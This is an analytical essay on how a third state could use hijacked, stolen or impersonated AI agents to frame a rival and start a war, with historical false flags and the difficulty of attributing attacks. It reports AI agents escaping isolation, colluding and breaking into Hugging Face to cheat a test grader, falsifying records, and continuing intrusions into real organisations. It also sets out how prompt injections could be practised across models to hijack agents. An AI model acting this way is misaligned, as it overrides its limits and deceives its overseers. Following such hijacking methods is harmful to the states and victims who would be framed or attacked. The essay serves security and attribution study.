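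A rate of 0.5 per cent sounds safe, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds passes one half after 139 attempts when p = 0.005, and after eight when p = 0.085. A catalyst that can plant its instructions in hundreds of places is therefore much more likely to succeed than one with a single chance, although each failed attempt also leaves text that the agent's owner may find.

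The catalyst could do much of its practising on other models. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, retested 2,679 of the successful attacks. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on weaker models were much less likely to work on stronger ones. Some models are also much easier to hijack than others. NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026, when none of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it, though it withstood fewer rounds of tailored attack than closed American models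 did. Westmark only wants a war, so it could frame whichever rival's agents were easier to hijack.

These figures are a limited guide to a catalytic attack, because participants in the competition saw the agent's whole conversation, knew exactly which action to aim for and had to control the agent for only one turn. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability of this kind, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen. Blacking out four cities might take many steps over several weeks, and the agent would have to keep following Westmark's wishes throughout. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) lists other threats to systems of agents besides planted text, including poisoned model updates, compromised channels between agents and phishing of human operators. An attacker who took over an operator's account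 would probably keep control for longer than one who planted a single message.

Criminals already take over other people's AI. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, describes an attacker's AI agent that finds exposed models, takes them over and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The attackers wanted free computing and weren't trying to frame anyone, but the models' owners still ended up supplying the AI for attacks they hadn't ordered.

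The owner of a hijacked agent has the best chance of noticing the hijacking, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that logs of an agent's actions are often too long for people to check. If Norland accused Sudland of an attack, Sudland would have a strong reason to read the logs, though the search might take hours or days. The attempt fails if Sudland stops the agent before it does serious harm, if the agent lacks the permissions or skill the attack requires, or if investigators find the planted instructions soon enough.

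### Impersonated agents

Impersonating an agent requires taking less from its owner than seizing a copy of the agent does. The catalyst can steal the owner's keys and use them with a different model, or it can imitate the owner's behaviour without the keys.

Stealing AI agents' keys can take little effort. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the cloud security company's researchers examined the public code of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, in January 2026 and found a database key within minutes. The key gave them access to 1.5 million agents' authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, some of which contained working credentials for other services. With these tokens, an outsider could post and send messages as any of the agents, including the best-known ones. The researchers also found that they could edit other agents'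 posts, and changed one to prove it.

Only about 17,000 people ran the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* concludes that weak checks combined with careless handling of keys made large-scale impersonation possible and left identities ambiguous.

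Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first fix, which protected the tokens, came 101 minutes later, but outsiders could still edit posts until 00:44. Moltbook closed the last gaps at 01:00, a little over three hours after Wiz made contact. According to Aviatrix, a network security company, Moltbook then reset all the agents' keys, which made any stolen ones useless. Moltbook acted only because Wiz told it about the problem. A military network should be much harder to get into than Moltbook, whose founder said he had not written a line of its code himself. Still, a state that kept a similar discovery to itself would have gone on holding valid keys until the owner noticed.

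Imitating behaviour takes longer, and the best-documented method is distillation, which trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Resellers ran networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once, and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Lawfare reports that OpenAI and Google described similar attacks on their models, including one of 100,000 queries on Gemini. According to MeriTalk, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning in September 2026 and put the total at billions of tokens (fragments of text) since late 2024.

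None of these companies is accused of trying to frame anybody; they wanted a better model to sell. Distillation also copies a model imperfectly. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the White House's science adviser said the resulting models were similar to the originals but didn't match their full capabilities. Distillation also leaves evidence with the original model's owner. Anthropic connected the accounts to the companies through network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and traced some of the accounts linked to DeepSeek to individual researchers. It found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the official warning lists which American model each company went after.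 An owner with records like these could tell the victim of an attack who had been studying the owner's agent.

Westmark would have a more basic problem, because Sudland doesn't sell its military agent. Westmark could only watch the agent from outside and instruct another model to imitate it, much as Balassone and colleagues did with published profiles of hacking groups. Small errors might then reveal the imitation. *AgentTrace* (2026) identifies models by the mistakes they make when passing exact strings of text to software tools, and by how they repair them. Models break text into pieces differently, so two models may both interpret a string correctly but make different errors when reproducing it. A model told to imitate Sudland's agent would probably still make its own mistakes.

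An agent's owner might notice within hours that the agent's keys were stolen if it sees them used from an unfamiliar address. If an attacker imitates the agent without stealing anything, the owner has no way to notice until someone complains.

### Weights without keys, and keys without weights

Suppose Westmark has the weights and harness of Sudland's AI agent but none of its keys. Westmark's copy behaves much like the agent Norland has watched for years, including its odd preferences and mistakes, but it can't sign messages as Sudland or log in to systems that require Sudland's credentials. Sudland can't take the files back, so Westmark can wait a year for the right crisis, though it would then be using an older version.

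If Westmark has only the keys, every message it signs passes the signature check, but the agent behind the messages may choose different tools, work at a different pace and fail in unfamiliar ways. Westmark also has to act before Sudland changes the keys. Stolen keys therefore suit a quick deception, such as a false order to another agent that checks only the signature, while stolen weights are better for a long intrusion that analysts will study afterwards.

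A missing signature may not protect Sudland much. States don't sign covert attacks, so Norland would expect a real Sudland operation to be unsigned. If an attack that caused a blackout did carry Sudland's valid signature, Norland might even suspect that someone was framing Sudland. Signatures are more useful for proving that an agent sent a message than for proving that it didn't carry out an attack, and they matter most when agents deal with each other openly.

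### When anyone can run the same model

In the example so far, Sudland uses its own model. If Sudland had instead built its agent on a model that anyone can download, Westmark wouldn't have to steal any weights. But Norland could also infer much less from the model about who sent the agent.

Suppose that a test recognises the model 99 per cent of the time and wrongly reports a match 1 per cent of the time. If only Sudland has the model, a match is 99 times as likely when Sudland is the attacker as when someone else is. If a third of the other suspects run the same model, a match is only about three times as likely when Sudland is the attacker. If Norland initially put the chance of Sudland's guilt at 50 per cent, a match would raise that to 99 per cent in the first case but only about 75 per cent in the second, even though the test is equally accurate in both.

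Capable models are spreading quickly. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, came out with open weights in June 2026, and CAISI rated its hacking abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Balassone and colleagues used Opus 4.6 to imitate state hacking groups, so within about four months anyone with enough chips could run something comparable. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with ten exploit-writing tasks, it refused none of them. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed a month later, and its developer planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The best American models got considerably further on average. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the result is not evidence that Kimi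 K3 could bring down a power grid.

For now, an attacker's skill still narrows the list of suspects. After OpenAI's escaped agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the agent's actions and still didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But DW quotes Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue as saying that the company had suspected a leading lab because the agent was so sophisticated. He was right, but the same guess will be less reliable once freely available models are as capable. Balassone and colleagues also expect attackers who adopt AI agents to converge on similar techniques, which would make style a weaker clue.

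If Sudland's agent runs on a public model, Westmark can impersonate it more easily, but a copy of the model is unconvincing unless Westmark also has Sudland's private memory or harness. A hijacked agent loses the least credibility, because it still uses Sudland's keys and runs on Sudland's machines. Hijacking also becomes easier, because Westmark can practise on an identical model on its own machines.

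| Route | Evidence left behind | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Seized copy | The owner's model, and its usual habits if the catalyst also took the harness; no valid signature and no link to the owner's machines | Getting the weights and harness out unnoticed, then attacking before the copy looks out of date |
| Hijacked agent | The owner's model, keys and network addresses; planted instructions or a misused operator account in the owner's records | Keeping control for long enough to do serious harm |
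| Impersonated agent with stolen keys | Valid signatures or logins, but unfamiliar behaviour and addresses | The owner can cancel the keys once it notices |
| Impersonated agent without keys | Familiar techniques, with another model's preferences and mistakes | Convincing a victim that has private records of the real agent |

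## Past false-flag attacks and how they were found out

Attackers have often posed as another country's soldiers or hackers, but rarely to start a war between two other parties. The most famous false flags, the staged border incidents of the 1930s, were pretexts for the attackers' own invasions. In September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in Manchuria, and used the explosion to justify occupying the region. On 31 August 1939 SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, and Germany invaded Poland the next morning. That November the Soviet Union accused Finland of shelling the Soviet village of Mainila, though Soviet troops had probably fired the shells, and invaded Finland four days later.

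Mukden comes closest to a catalytic war, because the officers acted without their government's approval and pulled it into a conquest. But ministers in Tokyo soon suspected the truth and went along anyway. Cases where the victim didn't know who had attacked it are better tests of the catalyst's plan, and most of those involve hackers.

### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998, as the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq for obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors, the Air Force noticed that somebody was breaking into unclassified military computers, including logistics systems. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise because the intruders were using a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. Some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Senior officials suspected Iraq, and John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called the intrusions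 the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

About three weeks after the first alarm, FBI agents searched the homes of two teenagers in California. In March, Israeli police arrested their eighteen-year-old mentor, Ehud Tenenbaum.

The teenagers hid behind other people's machines, as hackers routinely do, and one of those machines happened to be in the Gulf. Nobody had tried to frame Iraq, but American officials were already expecting trouble from Baghdad, so they suspected Iraq. Attacking during a crisis had been enough to produce the obvious suspect that Kahn worried about.

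The United States did not retaliate for the intrusions, which had done little harm. On 23 February, two days before the FBI's searches, Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, reached an agreement with Iraq that averted the bombing. If the talks had failed, the United States might have gone to war for other reasons while some of its officials still thought Iraq was attacking their computers.

### North Korean traces at the 2018 Winter Olympics

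The attack on the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, involved a deliberate attempt to frame someone else. Just before the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018, a self-spreading program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer froze the Games' computer systems. ITWeb's *Cybersecurity firm analyses Olympic Games malware* (2018) reports that it shut down display monitors, disabled the Wi-Fi and took the official website offline. It also hit two resort hotels, the French IT company Atos and a firm whose software automates parts of ski resorts, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*.

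One component of the program wiped files in almost the same way as a program from Bluenoroff, a branch of the North Korean hacking group Lazarus. Both overwrote files with zeroes, using a block of 4,096 bytes. Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, considered this a weak connection between the two programs. Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, explained that such similarities can mislead because two groups may have taken code from the same source, or one may have copied the other on purpose.

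A second clue, which looked much stronger, was also forged. Microsoft's programming tools leave a record called a Rich header in each program they build, listing the tools used. The wiper's header was identical to one in the Bluenoroff samples. Few programmers think about this record, so a match would normally be good evidence that the same people built both programs. But Igor Soumenkov, a researcher at Kaspersky, found that the header did not match the rest of the wiper. Somebody had copied the header from a Bluenoroff program. Another version of the wiper, which someone in France had uploaded to a virus-scanning service on the day of the ceremony, strengthened the researchers' conclusion.

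Kaspersky published this on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. Its researchers were certain about the forgery but did not know who was responsible. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* noted that the attackers' choice of privacy service and hosting company, and some of their other methods, resembled those of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. American intelligence officials had been telling reporters since late February that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was behind the attack and had tried to make it look North Korean. The British government publicly blamed Russia on 19 October 2020, 32 months after the attack, in a statement cited in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre. American prosecutors charged six GRU officers the same day.

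The disguise seems to have fooled few people for long. Security companies initially speculated about China, North Korea and Russia, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that the odd mixture of borrowed code might be a false flag meant to "dilute evidence and confuse researchers". South Korea did not retaliate against North Korea.

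Politics also made North Korea an unlikely culprit. Its athletes marched with South Korea's at the opening ceremony, and Kim Jong Un's sister attended, so the government had little reason to disrupt it. Russia had an obvious grievance, because the International Olympic Committee had banned its team for doping. Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, was still a useful group to frame because it had a record of destructive attacks, and formal models of deterrence suggest that attackers can hide more easily behind a habitual offender.

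The GRU may not have needed anyone to believe that North Korea was responsible. If it only wanted to avoid blame, a month of confusion was a decent result, and clues pointing to three countries were better than clues pointing to one. A catalyst would have been better off with clues pointing to one country, because it needs the victim to blame that country in particular.

Kaspersky cast serious doubt on North Korea's guilt years before any government formally charged the real attackers. Good evidence that the clues are forged may be enough to keep a victim from starting a mistaken war, even if the victim hasn't found the catalyst.

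### Turla and other countries' spies

Turla, a hacking group widely linked to Russia, took over the tools and servers of Iranian hackers and worked through them. British and American intelligence agencies disclosed this on 21 October 2019 in a joint advisory, the NSA's *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* (2019). (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled hacking group, usually working for a state, that stays in its targets' networks for a long time.) *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019), a summary by CISA, America's civilian cyber defence agency, identifies the Iranian group as APT34, also known as OilRig, citing the security company Symantec.

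Turla first acquired two of the Iranians' spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus, and the data it needed to operate them. It tested them on networks it had already broken into, then moved on to the Iranians' own victims. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019) reports that Turla used APT34's control servers to send out its own malicious code, entered these victims' networks, and could access the code needed to build "Iranian" tools of its own. The campaign lasted about 18 months and reached organisations in more than 35 countries, according to SC Media.

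Turla's use of Iranian hacking tools and servers is the closest known precedent for attacking with another state's AI agents. Turla gave orders through the Iranians' servers, as a catalyst would through a hijacked agent. It also ran their Neuron tool from its own machines, which was more like using a seized copy of an agent. Infoblox's *Turla APT Exploits Iranian APT Tools* (2019) relays the advisory's judgment that the Iranians were very likely unaware of the operation or not complicit in it. So a skilled intruder could work through another state's hacking operation for a long time, apparently without its owners noticing.

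The pattern of connections exposed Turla's involvement. In some cases, someone using an address associated with Iranian hackers had installed a spying program on a victim's network, and someone using an address associated with Turla later logged in to the same program. An investigator had to recognise both sets of addresses to see what had happened. A victim that found only the first set would have blamed Iran for everything and been partly right, since the Iranians had broken in first. This kind of frame is unusually hard to disprove because the suspect's own logs would show that it had been in the network.

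The investigators also needed time to get the attribution right. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described Turla's use of Neuron and Nautilus in January 2018, but apparently had not yet worked out whose tools they were. NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), the British version of the same document, presents the tools' likely Iranian origin as new information 21 months later.

There is no public sign that anyone punished Iran for what Turla did. But Turla was stealing information, which governments seldom go to war over, and it had no evident wish to get Iran into trouble. The same access could have been much more dangerous if used by an attacker who did. In June 2019, while Turla was still using it, President Trump approved an air strike on Iran for shooting down an American drone, then called it off. If someone had used APT34's servers to wipe an American port's computers that week, the first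 technical evidence would have pointed to Iran, which was already the obvious suspect.

Turla carried on after the disclosure. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Turla, which it calls Secret Blizzard, had used the tools or infrastructure of at least six other groups in seven years. From November 2022, Turla broke into the control servers of a Pakistan-based spying operation and used them to spy on the Afghan government and on Indian Army targets. The group also targets servers where other hackers store stolen data, so that it doesn't have to steal the data itself.

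India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars. An Indian analyst who traced an intrusion at an army office to these servers would have had good reason to blame Pakistan. However, Microsoft judges that Turla uses other groups' systems exclusively for espionage, and there is no sign that it wanted to provoke India. Microsoft published its account about two years after the first takeover it observed.

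### Drones that hit a third country

Drones allow similar deception with physical weapons, because an enemy can interfere with their navigation, capture them or copy their design. Several strikes in 2026 led to disputes over whether they were false-flag attacks, but the public evidence that anyone was deliberately framed is weak in every case.

On 7 May two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot about 40 kilometres from the border, damaging four empty tanks and hurting nobody. Three days later, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) treats his statement as the strongest public confirmation yet of a Russian tactic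 of sending Ukrainian drones towards Europe.

That reading goes further than Sybiha's words. Russia can jam the satellite signals that a drone steers by, which may leave it to drift, or spoof them, sending false signals that mislead the drone about where it is. A country that jams signals to protect its ports will send some drones astray without choosing where they land. Karpiak's *NATO fighters shot down a drone over Latvia* (2026), written for Radio Svoboda, reports that Latvia's armed forces also blamed Russian electronic warfare when NATO jets shot down another drone near the town of Balvi in August. The evidence reasonably supports the claim that Russian interference pushed Ukrainian drones off course, but the claim that Russia aimed them at Latvia is still an accusation by Russia's enemy.

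Russian state media outlet Sputnik reported in *Baltic States Provide Airspace for Ukrainian Drones Attacking Russian Infrastructure* (2026) that Mikhail Galuzin, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the Baltic countries had been enabling Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia.

If Russia did want to turn Latvia against Ukraine, it gained very little. Latvia's defence minister resigned after the prime minister said he had lost her trust, and Latvia and Lithuania asked NATO for better air defences, but nobody retaliated against Ukraine. It helped that Ukraine was a friend and quickly admitted the drones were its own. Drones kept coming. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four strayed into Baltic airspace on one night in November, and that officials in all three Baltic countries briefly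 told people to take shelter.

The argument over copied drones comes from the war that began when the United States and Israel struck Iran in late February 2026. It is undisputed that the American military used a copy of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone in combat, as Fortune (2026) reported on 1 March. According to EurAsian Times (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said openly that the copy, called LUCAS, was an Iranian design that the Americans had captured, taken apart and rebuilt. Iran's enemies therefore had a weapon that might be mistaken for Iran's own.

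Iran's military command then claimed that its enemies were using these copies to attack Turkey, Iraq and Kuwait so that Iran would take the blame. B92's *Shocking accusations from Tehran* notes that the command offered no evidence. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, repeated the claim and proposed a joint investigation, according to StratNews Global's *Drone War, Where Everybody Is Copying From Everybody Else*.

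A similar dispute had already arisen in Azerbaijan after a drone hit the airport in Nakhchivan, an Azerbaijani exclave on Iran's border, on 5 March and another landed near a school. *Aliyev Calls Iran Drone Strike In Azerbaijan's Nakhchivan Region 'Act Of Terror'* reports that President Ilham Aliyev demanded an apology and the prosecution of those responsible. Iran denied involvement and accused Israel of a false-flag operation, according to Airwars, a group that monitors harm to civilians in war. But a Telegram channel linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards described the target as a place where foreign officials were planning an attack on Iran, which is hard to reconcile with the denial.

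Azerbaijan threatened to retaliate, ordered its diplomats out of Tehran and closed the border to lorries. Three days after the strike, Iran's president phoned Aliyev, denied that Iran was responsible and promised an investigation. Azerbaijan reopened the border to cargo the next day, and the day after that it delivered 30 tonnes of humanitarian aid to Iran. Nobody had established who launched the drones, but both governments preferred to de-escalate, and the promised investigation gave them a way to do so.

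On 26 November drones killed two Italian technicians at an air-defence station in Kuwait. Italy and Kuwait blamed Iran. AFP's *Two Italians killed in drone attack in Kuwait* (2026) reports that an Iranian military spokesman blamed Israel and the United States, again without evidence, and that Araghchi offered both Kuwait and Italy a joint inquiry. Four days later, Iran's foreign ministry was still calling the attack a false flag, according to Xinhua's *Iran describes deadly drone attack on Kuwait as "false-flag" operation* (2026).

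Iran is more likely to be responsible, because AFP also reports that it had stepped up its attacks on Kuwait and Bahrain during the previous week. Italy's foreign minister described the weapons as "Iranian-made", but that is weaker evidence of Iranian responsibility than it once was. Wreckage can reveal a drone's model, and CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* describes how the United Arab Emirates displayed recovered pieces on 3 March and identified several kinds of Shahed. An American copy presumably has different parts inside, so an examination might distinguish it from an Iranian original. If someone had captured an intact Iranian drone and flown it again, all the parts would be genuine, and investigators would need to know where it took off. They would face the same difficulty with a seized copy of an AI agent.

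### The cases nobody knows about

In every hacking case the truth came out too late to help a government that had to decide quickly. Recorded Future first raised doubts about the Olympics attack after five days, the FBI needed about three weeks to reach the Californian teenagers, and both of Turla's takeovers went on for well over a year before the public heard of them. Norland, in the opening example, deliberated for one day. Governments often know more than they publish, so these figures overstate how long the victims themselves took to learn the truth. Even so, these cases give little reason to expect anyone to expose a good forgery within a day or two.

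Outsiders did much of the work of identifying the real attackers. Kaspersky could examine Olympic Destroyer because an affected ski resort was its customer, and British and American intelligence recognised the addresses of both Turla and the Iranians. A government in a crisis might well trust only its own analysts, and it would then lose much of this help.

No state in these cases went to war with the wrong party, but nobody can work out how often an attempt to provoke a war between other states would fail, because there is no confirmed attempt on record. The GRU and Turla probably wanted to avoid blame or to spy, and the teenagers of Solar Sunrise weren't trying to frame anyone. Only the drone cases involve an alleged attempt to turn one state against another, and those allegations remain unproven.

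The known false-flag attacks are only those that someone exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers carry out 50 clumsy false flags and 50 careful ones, and that investigators publicly expose 80 per cent of the clumsy ones but only 10 per cent of the careful ones. The public then knows of 40 clumsy operations and 5 careful ones, so almost nine in ten known cases are clumsy, although the true share is half. Analysts who learn from such a record will underestimate forgers' skill. A forger who has read Kaspersky's account also knows to check that a borrowed header fits the program.

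This bias is probably weaker for false flags that start wars. Historians study the outbreak of a major war for decades, and defeated governments lose control of their archives, which is partly why we know so much about Gleiwitz. But a successful catalyst might never have to open its archives, because it would have stayed out of the fighting. If a past war did begin this way, historians may still blame the country that the catalyst framed.

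People can also wrongly label an attack a false flag. A guilty government can call its own attack a false flag without penalty, as Iran's critics believe Iran has done repeatedly, and some of these false claims may end up in lists of suspected false-flag operations. The more such claims governments hear and dismiss, the harder it becomes for an owner whose weapon really was copied to be taken seriously.

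## Tracing an AI agent's attack to whoever ordered it

Attribution is the work of finding out who was responsible for an attack. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe it as reducing uncertainty on three levels, although people often treat it as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. On the tactical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in and what it did. On the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other information to work out what sort of operation it was. On the strategic level, a government asks who was behind it, why, and how much it matters. Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it", so the answer depends partly on how many people and how much time a government devotes to attribution.

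Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attributing cyber attacks and have traced much of the significant hacking, though he still calls the process tedious. The investigators were mostly tracking people, and an AI agent changes the evidence available to them.

### Layers of evidence

Technical traces are the commands, files and log entries an intruder leaves behind. AI has made them much quicker to read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that, after the July 2026 break-in, the company's own AI agents worked through the attack log in hours, a job that would usually take days. Commercial models had blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. But faster reading doesn't prevent a forger from planting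 a false trace, as the GRU did with the copied header in 2018.

Working habits include an intruder's favourite tools, the order in which it does things, its mistakes and the hours it keeps. Human hackers reveal something about where they live when they stop for the night or a public holiday, but an AI agent doesn't take these breaks. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. Investigators can learn more from an agent's habits about its model and harness than about the country of the person who started it.

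An attacker's infrastructure, meaning the machines, network addresses and accounts it works from, can easily lead investigators to a bystander. OpenAI's agents attacked from a program that someone else was hosting with Modal, a cloud company, and stored stolen credentials in a stranger's account on another service. An investigator who stopped at either would have suspected the wrong people. But Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the hosted program and used them to reconstruct the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face still had to correct what it had written about third parties on 30 July. The corrected account makes clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, had no part in running it for OpenAI.

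Intelligence from inside the suspect's organisation is the best evidence of who gave an order. In 2014, according to Dutch press reports, the Netherlands' intelligence service got into the network of APT29, a Russian hacking group, and used a security camera to watch its members come and go. An operation run by AI agents needs fewer people, so there are fewer to watch or overhear. But spying could still help clear an innocent suspect. If Norland were listening to Sudland's generals on the night of the blackout and heard them asking one another what had happened, that would be strong evidence that Sudland's government hadn't ordered the attack.

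Motive is easy to assess, but a catalyst can time an attack for when the agent's owner seems to have one. Motive can also mislead investigators when nobody is being framed. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying that people who hear of a cyberattack think of nation states and hacker groups, not "a company like OpenAI". The agents in that case were trying to cheat in a test, a motive few analysts would have considered.

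Rid and Buchanan's approach works best when the layers are independent, so that a mistake in one shows up as a conflict with another. A seized copy of an agent weakens that check because the commands it leaves behind and the habits it displays both come from the same stolen software. If both point to Sudland, Norland may mistake one piece of evidence for two.

### Model, account and order

Suppose Norland's analysts prove that the intruder was running on Sudland's model. They still don't know whose account or copy it was, or who told it to cut the power. Style and technical traces help identify the model. Finding the account or copy takes network records, login data or the help of whoever hosts the model. To learn who gave the order, they need the agent's instructions or a source close to the people who wrote them.

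When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it couldn't identify even the model the attacker was using. It wrongly thought this was either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was running both models itself, with some of their usual safeguards switched off for the test.

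OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents were responsible either. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nobody connected it to the break-in. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in the stranger's account, and warned Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face had already changed two of them after the attack. It then told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility the next day.

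The answer therefore came a week after the attack ended, from two organisations that each held half of the evidence. They made the connection when OpenAI warned Hugging Face about the credentials. Two rival governments would be much slower to share lists of stolen passwords.

### When nobody gave the order

It was still unclear who had ordered the attack. Wijk and his two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their written reasoning. The agents' instructions allowed them to attack only a practice target, through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. Around 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to learn how to fool the program that graded the test.

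Some of these agents were acting on assignments from other agents. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on to others. An investigator who traced these assignments back to their source would have found another agent rather than a human.

A suspicious government could doubt this account. The evidence that nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face came from the suspect, OpenAI, which let the investigators use its files. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed the list of questions with the investigators, and could remove information that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records, apparently all in small tests. None of this makes it likely that OpenAI secretly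 ordered the attack.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases where Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had mistakenly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In one case, the imaginary target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, reached several hundred rows of its data, and carried on after recognising that the system was real. In another case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the victim was real.

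The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything. If one of them had accused Anthropic in May, the company could have issued a false denial in good faith.

Anthropic did order its models to hack something, but not those organisations. Military agents often have orders to hack something too, and they may go beyond those orders. Sudland might tell its agent to map Norland's power grid and leave it running, and the agent might shut part of it down because that seemed useful for the task. Norland's analysts would then correctly trace the shutdown to Sudland's agent but wrongly conclude that Sudland had ordered it.

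Schneier thinks there would have been "an international crisis" if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had run on a Chinese company's model. He may well be right, since the American victim had gone to the FBI before anyone knew whose agents they were. In such a crisis, the possibility that nobody ordered the attack gives the victim a believable reason to wait and a guilty owner a believable excuse. It can also mislead an innocent owner whose agent somebody has hijacked. Sudland would find the attack in its logs but no order for it, and might apologise for a malfunction without noticing the text that Westmark had planted.

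| Attack | Model | Who was running it | Who ordered the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Claude | Customers of Anthropic | A Chinese state-sponsored group, in Anthropic's judgment |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Nobody |
| Three organisations, from April 2026 | Three Claude models | Anthropic, with a testing partner | Nobody ordered an attack on these organisations |
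| The blackout in Norland (invented) | Sudland's military model | Westmark | Westmark |

### An experiment in imitating hackers

When nobody shares findings, investigators have to rely more on attackers' habits. *Synthetic APTs*, from June 2026, tested how well AI agents can fake those habits. Balassone and colleagues gave one attacking model, Claude Opus 4.6, the identities of five hacking groups: APT28 and APT44 of Russia's GRU, APT29 of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the Chinese group APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus. They based the instructions for each identity on the group's page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques and the groups that use them.

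The agents attacked two practice networks. One represented a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other, the military scenario, represented a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. Another AI agent, either Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model, defended each network and had half an hour to prepare. Testing each of the five identities on both networks against both defenders took 20 runs of about six hours each. The attackers won only on the company network, because barriers between parts of the military network contained them whichever group they imitated.

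Balassone and colleagues then compared the techniques that each agent used with the published profile of the group it was imitating. Two measures matter here:

precision = matching techniques / all techniques the agent used

recall = matching techniques / all techniques in the group's profile

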